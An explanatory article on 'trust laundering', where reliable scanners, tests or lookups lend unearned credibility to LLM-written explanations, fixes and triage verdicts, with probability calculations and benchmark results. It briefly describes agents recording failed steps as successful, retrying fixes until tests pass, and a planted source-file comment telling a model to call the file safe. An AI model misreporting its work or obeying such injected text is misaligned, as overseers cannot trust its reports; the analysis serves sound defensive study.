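# Trust laundering: when reliable automated signals lend their authority to unreliable generated text

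## What trust laundering means and where it arises

Many automated systems now combine a dependable check, such as a security scan, a software test or a document lookup, with a language model that uses the result to write an explanation, a verdict, a repair or an answer. Trust laundering occurs when a reader or another program mistakenly trusts the model's text as much as the check's result, even though nothing has checked what the model added. The name borrows from money laundering, in which money of doubtful origin passes through a respectable business and comes out looking like its earnings.

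### A scanner alert and what a model adds to it

A web application might look up users by pasting the name from each web request into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Anyone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name may then be able to make the database run it. This flaw is called SQL injection, and automated scanners look for it. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for analysing source code, has a rule for it in Python programs. According to GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the rule concerns database queries that a program builds from user-provided data without sufficiently sanitizing that data, i.e. making it harmless. CodeQL raises an alert when it finds a path from the web request to such a query.

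That alert covers only whether user data reaches this query unsanitized. The team that receives it also wants to know why the code is like this, how bad the problem is and what should replace the code. Software companies now pass these questions to a language model. GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* describes how its Copilot Autofix feature builds a prompt from the alert data, short snippets of code around the points the user data passes through, the first ten or so lines of each file involved, and the help text for the rule. The model returns a code change and a written explanation of it. GitLab's *Explain vulnerabilities with AI* presents a similar feature in a competing product as a way to understand a vulnerability, how someone could exploit it and how to fix it. GitLab says that for this feature it sends outside AI providers the vulnerability's title, its identifiers and the filename,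 so an account of how an attacker would proceed may rest largely on general knowledge of that type of flaw.

A company dashboard could merge everything into one report under a single "Detected" badge. The report might contain the following.

| Statement in the report | Where it comes from | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| User input reaches the query on this line without sanitization | Scanner | The scanner's rule, which has just run |
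| Cause: the programmer relied on a check at login that does not cover this page | Language model | Reading the login code |
| Severity: an attacker could read every customer record | Language model | Finding out what the database account may read and who can reach the page |
| Fix: a rewritten query | Language model | A second scan, and tests of the lookup |

The badge is accurate only for the scanner's finding. But all four statements appear under it in the same typeface, so a reader can't tell which of them came from the scanner.

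Severity is the least clear of them, because CodeQL alerts do carry a severity score, although it does not measure the flagged code. According to GitHub's *Code scanning alerts*, engineers calculate the score once for each rule, by taking the 75th percentile of the severity scores of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in the same class of weakness. The SQL injection rule has a score of 8.8 out of 10, and its alerts carry that score whatever data the database holds. When the model writes that an attacker could read every customer record, it makes a claim about this particular application, which neither the rule nor the score addresses.

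The fix can mislead in a different way. GitHub's page on the rule shows three versions of the same query. One pastes the username straight into the SQL and is vulnerable. Another passes the username separately, as a parameter, and is safe. The third also uses a parameter but puts quotation marks around the placeholder, which makes the query vulnerable again because most database libraries insert their own quotes. The added quotes look like extra care, so a hurried reviewer could easily approve them. GitHub warns that Autofix may suggest changes that leave the vulnerability in place, fix it only partly or introduce a new one, and that the system doesn't understand what the programmer intended.

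The scanner is a detector, a step that produces a signal by checking for a defined condition. Its alert is a reliable signal if the detector's error rate is known and low for one stated question. GitHub puts the SQL injection rule's precision, the share of its alerts that are true, in the category "high", but a team would have to measure the rate on its own code. The model performs a generative step, in which a language model writes something new. A handoff passes one step's output to the next step or to a reader. The example has two handoffs, one from the scanner to the model and one from the dashboard to whoever reads the report.

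### The conditions

Trust laundering requires four things together:

1. A signal is reliable for one stated question.
2. A generative step takes the signal and produces an output that answers further questions.
3. No new check tests those further answers.
4. A reader or a later program gives them the signal's credibility all the same.

Reliability is specific to a component and the question it answers, and it can drop sharply when another component answers from the same evidence. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, measured such a drop in industrial monitoring. When a tank level or vessel temperature departs from its expected value, conventional detectors classify the cause as a process change, an instrument failure or data corruption in transit. On 260 simulated incidents, the detectors named the right cause 90% of the time. Four language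 models, given the detectors' evidence but not their verdict, were right 47% to 59% of the time. These were small models that ran on a single graphics card, and a frontier model might well do better, so the exact size of the gap matters less than the fact that a detector's accuracy cannot be used as a measure of a model's.

Klymenko therefore leaves the decision to the detectors and has the models write only the explanation. This keeps the models from overruling a correct verdict but offers no protection when the detectors are wrong, as they were in 26 of the incidents. Every explanation the system accepted for those incidents stated the wrong cause. Because the explanation restates the verdict, an operator who takes it for a second opinion counts the same evidence twice.

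The missing check matters because a check can end the problem. A gate is a check that an output must pass before anyone uses it, such as a test suite or a repeated scan. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes a newer version of the feature in which an AI agent writes a fix and validates it, for example by running CodeQL again. The agent keeps revising the fix until it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. If the alert has disappeared on the second scan, that result directly supports the claim "this change clears the alert", and believing the claim is reasonable. The second scan does not test the explanation printed beside the fix or the sentence about customer records. GitHub also says that the agent runs a standard set of rules, so it cannot confirm fixes for alerts that came from custom rules or from the extended security set.

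The last condition is that the recipient treats the unchecked claim as if it had been checked. If everyone treats it as unchecked, it can still be useful as a suggestion. GitLab tells its users that it cannot guarantee the model's explanations are correct and that they should use them with caution; a developer who does so is not laundering trust. GitHub puts the findings from its AI search for leaked passwords in a separate list, where each alert notes that AI detected it. Such labels have to counter a strong tendency to trust generated text, though. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study which found that generated explanations can make it harder for people to notice that an AI's answer is wrong. Software can make the same mistake without a human reader. For example, a script that merges any generated fix as long as the original alert came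 from a high-precision rule treats the fix as if it were as reliable as the rule.

### Where the conditions meet

Trust laundering arises constantly in software development through CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automated building, testing and release of software. A CI/CD pipeline consists largely of automated checks. Programmers learn that when a check reports a problem, something is usually broken, and they extend that trust to an AI model added to the pipeline. In an account published by USENIX, an engineer describes inserting an AI assistant between the automated tests and human review. The assistant told a programmer to remove an import (a borrowed code library) as unused, although the file called it a few lines further down. An ordinary code checker would have looked for the call, but the engineer concluded that the model had guessed from patterns. The engineer's remedy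 was to treat the assistant's comments as advisory unless something had validated them.

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question, produces a less obvious form of trust laundering. The lookup is dependable, in that the document exists, it concerns the right subject, and the reader can open it, but the model writes the sentence that cites it. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage which says that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, cited in support of the statement that they were. A reader who checks only that the link works will come away with a stronger belief than the passage supports.

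Trust laundering can also arise in triage, where people decide which alerts or cases to close and which to examine further. Security teams receive more alerts than they can study, and a model can read each one and write a verdict. GitLab, for example, offers automatic analysis of its critical and high-severity findings to identify likely false positives. The generated verdict may contradict the original alert by labeling it a false positive. If that verdict then appears in the alert's own record, under the detector's name, readers can mistake it for a result of the scan.

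### Hallucination, prompt injection and automation bias

A language model hallucinates when it produces content that is false or has no support in its sources, as with the comment about the unused import. Trust laundering gives a claim credit it has not earned, even if the claim happens to be true. Suppose the database account in the scanner example really can read every customer record. The report is then correct, but a team that took the sentence for a scanner finding has still made a mistake, since it would have believed the sentence just as firmly had it been false. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes the same distinction between hallucination, which is wrong content, and the failure it describes, in which content gains unearned standing whether it is right or wrong. The two often occur together, and a hallucination does much more harm when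 laundering leads a reviewer to accept it than when the reviewer reads it sceptically and rejects it.

Prompt injection requires an attacker to plant instructions in text that a model will read, such as a comment in a source file that tells the model to call the file safe. In the scanner example, nobody has to act in bad faith, and the scanner, the model and the dashboard can all work as designed. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, makes this point about a related failure, in which a summary keeps the claim that an action is authorized but omits the note that nobody verified it. Hu acknowledges that an attacker could exploit this omission, but ordinary summarizing can cause it without any harmful text entering the system.

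Automation bias is the concept closest to trust laundering and the easiest to confuse with it, but it can occur without any generated text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of this tendency. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission, a distinction taken from research on human operators. An error of commission is acting on a machine's bad advice, as when a developer believes a scanner's false alarm. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a developer assumes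 that a file without alerts has no flaws.

Trust laundering is narrower than automation bias. A reader may trust the scanner only as much as its record deserves, yet extend that trust to sentences the scanner did not produce. The usual advice to be more sceptical of machines is therefore a clumsy remedy, because it leads people to discount the good signal along with the doubtful text. The party that over-relies need not be human. *Trusting the Tool* applies the idea of automation bias to language models that audit code with the help of a scanning tool, and examines whether they rely too heavily on the tool's assurances.

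### An unsettled name

Writers do not agree on a name for this effect, and some use "trust laundering" for something else. NHI Management Group's glossary entry *Trust Laundering* applies the term to untrusted content that gains authority by passing through a tool that assumes the source is safe, or merely by sitting in a trusted location such as a shared internal folder. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) likewise counts a trusted tool that echoes an attacker's text among its "laundering channels". Both uses start with untrusted material that gains authority, whereas the scanner example starts with a reliable signal whose authority spreads to whatever a model writes next.

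Research papers have added several related terms. Romanchuk and Bondar use "semantic laundering" to mean accepting a weakly supported statement as an observation because it arrived through a trusted interface. Wang and colleagues use "citation laundering" to mean citing a relevant source for a stronger claim than it supports. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses the same term for several pages that repeat one weak source and so pass for independent confirmation. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that record a step as successful and base their next decision on that record, even when the environment shows that the step failed. Outside academic research, Tech Policy Press's *AI trustwashing changes how consumers judge credibility* describes how generated answers gain credibility by appearing in search engines, email programs and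 other tools people already trust.

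## How reliable the output of a chain of steps is

The scanner report contains a chain of three claims: a flaw exists, it has a certain cause, and a certain change removes it. The chance that all three are right depends on every step and is usually lower than the scanner's past accuracy. A team can estimate how much lower by auditing past cases to find how often each step was right.

### Multiplying the steps

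By the chain rule of probability:

P(whole output right) = P(alert true) × P(diagnosis right, given a true alert) × P(fix right, given a true alert and a right diagnosis)

Suppose that 95% of the scanner's alerts are true, that the model correctly diagnoses 80% of the true ones, and that 75% of its fixes are right when the alert and diagnosis are both right. (These figures are invented, as are the gate's pass rates below.) The probability that all three steps are right is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.57. Out of 1,000 reports, 950 start from a real flaw, 760 also diagnose it correctly, and 570 also repair it. A reader who applies the scanner's 95% to the whole report is 38 percentage points too confident, even though 95% is correct for the scanner.

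The word "given" matters because if the model's diagnoses were measured over all alerts, including false ones, only 76% would be right. Multiplying that by 95% gives 72%, which counts the same false alarms twice. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate the general problem with two steps that each succeed only if a coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying their overall rates gives a quarter, but the true chance that both succeed is a half. If the second step succeeds only on tails instead, the product is still a quarter, but the true chance is zero.

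If a team doesn't know how reliable each step is when the earlier steps are correct, it can only set limits on the chain's reliability. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that this reliability is at most that of the weakest step and at least one minus the sum of the steps' error rates. If 95%, 80% and 75% were overall rates, the chain's reliability could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. In practice, errors often cluster. When Lin and colleagues ran agents through simulated household tasks, multiplying the overall rates underestimated the agents' reliability beyond the first few steps.

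A model may misjudge why the programmer left the query unprotected and still write a sound replacement. The 57% figure would then be correct for the whole report but too low for the fix alone. For simplicity, the example and the calculations below count such a fix as wrong.

### What a passing check adds

Now add a gate, say a second scan plus some tests, that passes 98% of right fixes and 40% of wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a fix which passes is right:

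P(right, given a pass) = (0.57 × 0.98) / (0.57 × 0.98 + 0.43 × 0.40) ≈ 0.76

Of the 570 right fixes, 559 pass, and so do 172 of the 430 wrong ones. The gate therefore raises the share of fixes that are right from 57% to 76%, but a reader who applies the scanner's 95% to a passing fix is still 19 points too confident. A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass here, since only 11 of the 269 rejected fixes, or 4%, were right.

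Aksu expresses the same result in odds, the number of right outputs for each wrong one. A gate multiplies the odds by its pass rate for right outputs divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. Here the multiplier is 0.98 / 0.40 = 2.45, so the odds rise from about 1.3 to about 3.2. If a gate passes right and wrong outputs equally often, the multiplier is 1 and a pass is no evidence that an output is right.

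A gate can even have a multiplier below 1. *CVeDRL* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to software tests that may themselves be faulty or may never run the part of the program that contains the error. Under its assumptions, passing raises confidence only if a test's reliability exceeds 1 / (1 + coverage), where coverage is the average share of the program's branches that the tests exercise. If the tests cover half the branches, they must be right more than two-thirds of the time, and below that level wrong programs pass more often than right ones.

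The calculation also assumes that each flaw gets one attempt, or at least that every attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that keeps revising until something passes breaks this assumption, because it resolves the easy flaws early and spends later attempts on flaws that it rarely fixes correctly. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that wrong programs that pass their tests become more common as the number of attempts grows.

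### Checks that make the same mistakes

A second gate with the same pass rates multiplies the odds by 2.45 again, raising confidence to about 89%, if its errors are independent of the first gate's. Independence here means that, among wrong fixes, knowing that one gate let a fix through does not help predict whether the other will. A third such gate would raise confidence to the 95% that the careless reader assumed at the start.

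Running the first gate again adds nothing if it applies the same rules to the same code, because it will pass exactly the fixes it passed before. Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes.

| Checks passed | Right outputs left, of 570 | Wrong outputs left, of 430 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 430 | 57% |
| One gate | 559 | 172 | 76% |
| The same gate, run twice | 559 | 172 | 76% |
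| Two gates, error correlation 0.25 | 550 | 95 | 85% |
| Two gates, independent errors | 547 | 69 | 89% |

The correlation of 0.25 was measured, but on a different task. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 open-weight language models judge the same claims and found that the errors in their answers were correlated at about that level. Reading the verdicts from the models' internal states instead of their answers made them more accurate but no more independent of each other.

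Errors in different steps correlate when they share a cause. Suppose one model writes both the fix and its tests, and wrongly believes that quotation marks around a query's placeholder are harmless. It will probably write the flawed query and omit the test that would expose it. Using a different model for the tests doesn't fully remove the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. A team that replaces a weak checker with a strong one may therefore gain accuracy but lose some independence.

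A large number of checks can hide how little independent evidence they provide. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic checker's verdicts on eight answers that a small model gave to the same prompt. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Aksu derives the ceiling for majority votes, showing that with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

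Using different kinds of checks can reduce the overlap in their errors, though the errors can still be far from independent. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal specifications of what a program should do, either twice in one language or once in each of two. On one set of programming tasks, when both specifications were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time with one language and 21.9% with two. On another set, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

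### Precision, base rates and calibration

The first factor in the chain, the 95%, is the scanner's precision, which depends as much on the code being scanned as on the scanner itself. Imagine a detector that flags 95% of vulnerable queries and 5% of safe ones. In a codebase where half the queries are vulnerable, 95% of its alerts are true. In one where 1 query in 20 is vulnerable, only 50% are. The detector classifies 95% of queries correctly in both codebases, so its accuracy alone doesn't reveal the difference.

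The base rate is the share of cases that really have the condition, here the share of queries that are vulnerable. It affects the whole chain. If the precision is 50% and the other rates stay the same, the output is right 30% of the time, and a fix that passes the first gate is right 51% of the time instead of 76%. The other rates might well change too, because tests that catch crude mistakes in one codebase may miss subtle ones in another.

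Accuracy is especially misleading when most cases have the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) used a set of 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. A program that dismissed every warning in that set would be 80% accurate but miss every bug.

A detector's figure also applies only to what the detector checks. The scanner's 95% doesn't measure whether an outsider can reach the page, so a team would have to measure that separately.

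Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the output is right. If a dashboard labels fixes "76% likely to be right", about 76 of every 100 fixes with that label should be right. A calibrated figure may not be very informative. In the example, a dashboard that put 76% on every passing fix would be perfectly calibrated but would not help readers find the quarter that are wrong.

Asking the model for its confidence is an unreliable shortcut. In experiments with four models, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run. Calibrating each step is not enough, because the product of calibrated confidences can still be wrong for the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a calibrator on features of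 the entire run. The calibrator transferred well to new tasks but showed limits when the data shifted, so calibration, like precision, holds best for the population on which it was measured.

### When confidence can rise

Confidence falls when a step adds a claim that could be wrong, but it can rise when a step brings new evidence about a claim already made. Removing false alarms is the best example. According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), code analysers often assume that every path through a program is possible, to miss as few flaws as possible. They therefore flag paths that can never run. They also fail to recognize a project's own sanitizing functions. A model that reads the surrounding code can identify both the impossible paths and the sanitizing functions.

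If a reviewing model kept 95% of the 40 bugs and 10% of the 160 false alarms among the kernel warnings, it would pass on 38 bugs and 16 false alarms. Precision would rise from 20% to 70%, but two bugs would be missed. The greater confidence in the remaining warnings would be justified because the reviewing model uses code that the first analysis did not use or could not interpret. In an industrial study, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method classified 93–94% of warnings correctly. The study also reports that models still struggle with warnings that depend on distant parts of a program or on complex constraints, so the figure may not hold for a codebase with more of these.

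*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* describes Evident, a system that gives the model a smaller role. The model writes a small program that reproduces the relevant context, and a conventional analyser determines whether the reported error can occur there. When the experimenters let the model make the final decision instead, the system dismissed some real bugs. The model supplied the new evidence in both versions, but only the first left the decision to the analyser, whose reasoning people can check.

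A model can explain a false alarm as fluently as a real one, so a fluent explanation should not change a reader's confidence in an alert. Such an explanation only restates the verdict, as in Klymenko's monitoring system. Aksu proves that no series of checks using the same evidence can beat the best possible decision from that evidence. A second reading can still help if the first was careless, but only up to that limit.

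### Trust discounting

The product rule counts a failed step as a wrong output, whereas subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's formalism for reasoning with uncertain beliefs, counts it as missing information. In subjective logic, an opinion about a statement is represented by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability one would assign without evidence. The opinion can be reduced to a single probability, which is the belief plus the product of the uncertainty and the base rate.

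Trust discounting applies when a reader learns something from a source of doubtful reliability. In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, Jøsang multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by the reader's belief in the source, and whatever this removes becomes uncertainty. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, instead multiply by the overall probability that the source is trustworthy. In their example, this probability is 0.50, and the source reports belief 0.45, disbelief 0.35 and uncertainty 0.20. The reader ends up with belief 0.225, disbelief 0.175 and uncertainty 0.60.

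Suppose a reader gives the scanner-and-model chain a trust of 0.57, and the report contains an unqualified claim that its fix is right. Discounting gives belief 0.57, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.43. If the base rate is zero, the probability is 57%, the same as under the product rule. If the reader uses a base rate of 0.5 out of habit, the probability is 79%, and 22 points of that come from the base rate rather than from evidence.

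The better treatment depends on the claim. A fix that rests on a false alarm has failed, so the product rule suits it. The sentence about customer records could be true even if the model guessed it, so a reader who loses trust in the model should become uncertain about the sentence, which is the result discounting gives. Subjective logic can also express the product rule, because its operator for "both statements are true" multiplies their probabilities.

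Discounting still requires independence. Jøsang assumes that the opinions in a chain of advisers are independent, and so does not allow the same adviser to appear twice. When opinions share evidence, Jøsang and colleagues average them instead of accumulating them. They compare this to a jury, where twelve jurors who heard the same testimony do not make the verdict more certain than a few would.

No experiment settles which discounting formula is correct, and Jøsang and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks a benchmark for comparing them. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a simple alternative in which, if a source is certain that a message is false, the reader becomes equally certain, however little the reader trusts the source. That seems plainly wrong for most advice, but only intuition supports that judgment.

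### Propagating uncertainty through language-model agents

Recent methods try to estimate uncertainty while an agent runs, since this information can be lost between steps. For example, a model may assign similar probabilities to two diagnoses but pass on only the likelier one, which the next step then treats as settled. Passing on a confidence score as well may not be enough. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that what a score refers to can change along the way, for example from one draft answer to the fitness of the whole system, while the number stays the same.

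*SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) computes an uncertainty for each step from the probabilities the model gives to its own words. It multiplies each uncertainty by a weight, then takes the square root of the average of the squares (the root mean square). A step gets a higher weight if it drifts from the question or if its action fits poorly with what the agent observed. The method assumes that drift and poor fit reflect how badly a run is going, and its preferred version learns the weights from labelled runs. The score separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods, but it ranks runs and does not give a probability of success. Because the score is an average, an easy extra step can lower the total uncertainty, whereas under the product rule an extra claim can never make the whole more likely to be right.

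*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of each decision into a part from the current step and a part inherited from earlier decisions. It estimates the inherited part by sampling several decisions at each step and measuring how strongly later choices depend on earlier ones. The method assumes that the same decisions always produce the same observations and that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. It also measures how much the model's choices vary, not how often they are wrong, so a model that misreads the login code the same way every time would look certain.

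*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Bayes' rule. It passes on a set of weighted candidate answers and part of the model's internal representation, and a trained component revises the weights when new evidence arrives. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, it rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 80% of the time, against 70% for the best rival method. It requires access to the model's internals and labelled training data. The first step also fixes the list of candidates, so later evidence cannot add a missing diagnosis. The tests used two small models on question-answering and mathematics tasks, so a team would have to check the method's probabilities again before relying on them for software repair.

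## How a claim's evidential status changes between components

The calculations above assume that a reader can tell which step produced each claim. This information is part of the claim's evidential status, meaning what is known about how the claim arose and what, if anything, checked it. Software often passes on a claim without its status, so the recipient cannot tell which error rate applies.

### How agent software stores a tool's result

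An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a weather service. The model writes a request naming the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read on its next turn. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a result for the company's Claude models carries the identifier of the request it answers, usually some content, and a flag if the tool failed. In one example, the get_weather tool returns "15 degrees", and no field records whether that number came from a thermometer, a forecast or a guess.

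The Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers annotate a result with its intended audience, priority and time of last change, but these annotations don't cover how the content was produced. Developers can also declare the structure that a tool's results must have, so that software can reject a result that doesn't fit. This checks only form, so an invented temperature passes as long as it is a number. Developers can describe a tool's behaviour in its definition, but the protocol requires software to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

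A tool's result can itself come from a language model. LangChain's *Subagents*, a guide to a popular library for building agents, shows how to wrap a second model as a tool that the main agent can call. The code returns the second model's last message as the tool's result. In one illustration, the main agent sends a research subagent a question about the weather in Tokyo, receives "Currently 72°F, sunny" and passes this on to the user. The subagent may have looked up the weather, but the main agent receives only its final message, which would look the same if the reading were invented. *Multi Agent*, which documents testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the same arrangement, in which an agent offered as a standard tool receives one string of text and returns its last message.

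An engineer can still use such a result's identifier to find the original request, which includes the tool's name. But developers choose these names, so a tool called "research" could be a search engine, a model, or a model that uses a search engine.

Software can store different kinds of output in different formats. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) announced a tool that lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one in the middle of a task. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the advice comes back in its own type of block, so a program reading the record can distinguish it from, say, a weather reading. The block's type shows which component produced the advice but not whether anything checked it. The advisor has no tools of its own and works only from the conversation so far, so it cannot look anything up. Some advisor models return their advice to the developer encrypted, so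 an auditor could count the consultations but not read them.

### Semantic laundering and the three classes of tool

In January 2026 Romanchuk and Bondar formally described what goes wrong when software stores opinions and readings in the same way. They define a claim's warrant as a pair ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations that ground the claim and I is the set of inference rules that lead from O to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Semantic laundering happens when a claim with a weak warrant crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with a strong one even though no new observation or validated rule was added.

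One example is a tool that asks a model to diagnose a patient's symptoms. The model answers "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin", which is a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65. The software records the answer as an observation, although nobody has examined the patient, and the agent may then state it without qualification.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to a problem that the philosopher Edmund Gettier raised in 1963. A person can have a true belief and apparently good reasons for it, even though those reasons have no connection to what makes it true, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. If the patient does have pneumonia, the agent's record is likewise correct by accident. Reading the correct time from a stopped clock is rare, but software that files every tool result as an observation will routinely create such cases.

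Their remedy is to sort tools into three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the outside world. A computation, such as sorting or filtering, transforms existing observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims. Software may treat the output of an observer or a computation as an observation, but a generator's claims stay weak whichever interface delivers them. In the scanner example, CodeQL would be a computation because it derives its alerts from the source code by fixed rules, and the model that explains the alerts would be a generator.

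The classes describe tools, which causes a problem when generated text is stored. A database query may return a paragraph that a model wrote last week. The result shows that the database contains the paragraph, but it isn't evidence that the paragraph is true. To prevent laundering here, the software would have to store the class with each claim and keep it when another tool fetches the claim.

### Whether self-licensing is inevitable

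Romanchuk and Bondar's central result is a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing". It says that circular justification is unavoidable in any agent software that meets three assumptions:

1. The software treats what the agent writes and what its tools return as interchangeable claims.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It decides whether the agent may assert a claim, must qualify it or must refuse, and claims written by models can influence that decision.

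In the proof, an agent proposes that a scanner alert is a false alarm. It calls an "expert" tool, which passes the proposal to a second model, and the second model agrees. Under the second assumption, the software records this agreement as an observation, and under the third, the agreement can help decide whether the agent may assert its original proposal. The second model's output has then licensed the first's, although neither model has received new information about the code. Romanchuk and Bondar add that a stronger second model wouldn't help, since it too would produce claims, not observations. They conclude that using one model to judge another's work is unsound unless the software separates such claims from observations.

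The proof establishes less than the word "inevitable" suggests. It constructs one run in which an opinion licenses another opinion, which shows that software of this kind cannot rule such runs out. It doesn't show that every decision is circular, or even that many are. An agent whose only tools are sensors could satisfy all three assumptions without ever receiving another model's opinion from a tool. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this, noting that the second assumption causes trouble only when some tools are generators. Finding out how often laundering happens in practice would require measurements, which they don't provide.

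The last step of the proof also has a gap. It infers that the same process produced both claims because they have the same type, and then infers circularity from that. But a type describes how software stores a claim, not whether two models make the same mistakes, which only testing can reveal. Two radiologists who read the same scan also produce statements of the same kind, and the second can still catch an error by the first. The second reading would be worthless, with a multiplier of 1, if the second radiologist agreed with whatever the first had written.

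A model's verdict can therefore count as evidence if someone has measured how often it is wrong. LaunderBench, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, measures this by giving models sets of web pages and asking whether the claim in each set rests on independent primary sources or on a single weak one. The claim was weakly supported in 100 sets and well supported in 96. GPT-4o flagged 97 of the weak claims and none of the well-supported ones. If it leaves a claim unflagged, the odds that the claim is well supported rise by a factor of 1.00 / 0.03, or about 33, so a reader who starts at 50% should move to 97%. GPT-4.1-mini also flagged none of the well-supported claims, but it flagged only 61 of the weak ones. Its factor is about 2.6, which takes the reader from 50% to 72%. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 91 weak claims but recognized only 10 of the 96 well-supported ones, so its verdicts provided almost no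 evidence.

All three models are generators and read the same pages. How much weight their verdicts deserved depended on their error rates, and a rule that ranks every generator's output as weak would ignore those rates. Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition arguably allows for a check whose error rate has been measured, because testing a checker produces new observations about it.

These factors apply only to claims like the ones in the test, and in full only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the mistakes already in the claim. A model that errs on 3% of all weak claims may err far more often on those the first model got wrong. If the mistakes are only partly independent, the check still provides some evidence, as in the earlier example of two gates with correlated errors.

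Romanchuk and Bondar are right that rereading adds no observations. A person or program still has to look up what the database account is allowed to read, no matter how many models reread the scanner's alert.

The case for separating the classes also withstands these objections, and the calculation adds another reason for it. If the record shows that a verdict came from GPT-4o, a program can look up the model's error rate and apply the factor of 33, but it has no rate to apply if the record shows only that a tool returned the verdict.

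### When many pages repeat one guess

LaunderBench's main experiment concerns a kind of laundering that can begin with genuine observations. For example, a search tool may fetch five pages that all contain a claim, four of which copied it from the fifth. A model errs if it counts these pages as five independent pieces of evidence.

Each of the 100 weak-origin scenarios contains five pages and shows which pages cite which. The pages are about something invented, so that models cannot answer from memory. In one scenario, four pages state without hedging that "Karneth bronze" melts at 924°C. All four cite a blog whose author melts scrap in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading and calls the figure a hunch. In the matched control, the figure comes from a laboratory measurement and a certified registry entry, neither of which cites the other. Ninety-six of the scenarios have such a control.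 The model under test answers a question about the claim and states how well established the answer is. A second model then judges whether the answer presents the claim as established. When five people labelled 72 of the same answers, their majority verdict on this point matched the judge's every time.

The first two columns of figures below give the results of this experiment. The last two come from a further test that varies only the citation links.

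| Model | Weak origin, called established | Control, called established | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
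| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Seven models labeled the echoed claim established in 29% to 96% of the weak-origin scenarios, and the other five did so in 0% to 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they weren't rejecting everything. Of the five, Sonnet accepted the fewest controls, but 13 of its 20 rejections mentioned the experimenters' placeholder web addresses. With a plainer prompt that didn't ask about the strength of the evidence, Sonnet accepted 94 of the 96 controls and still rejected every weak claim.

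Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the answers that described a weak claim as established cited agreement between several sources. But when one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model described the claim as established more than 4% of the time. The models could use a claim's evidential status when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the pages.

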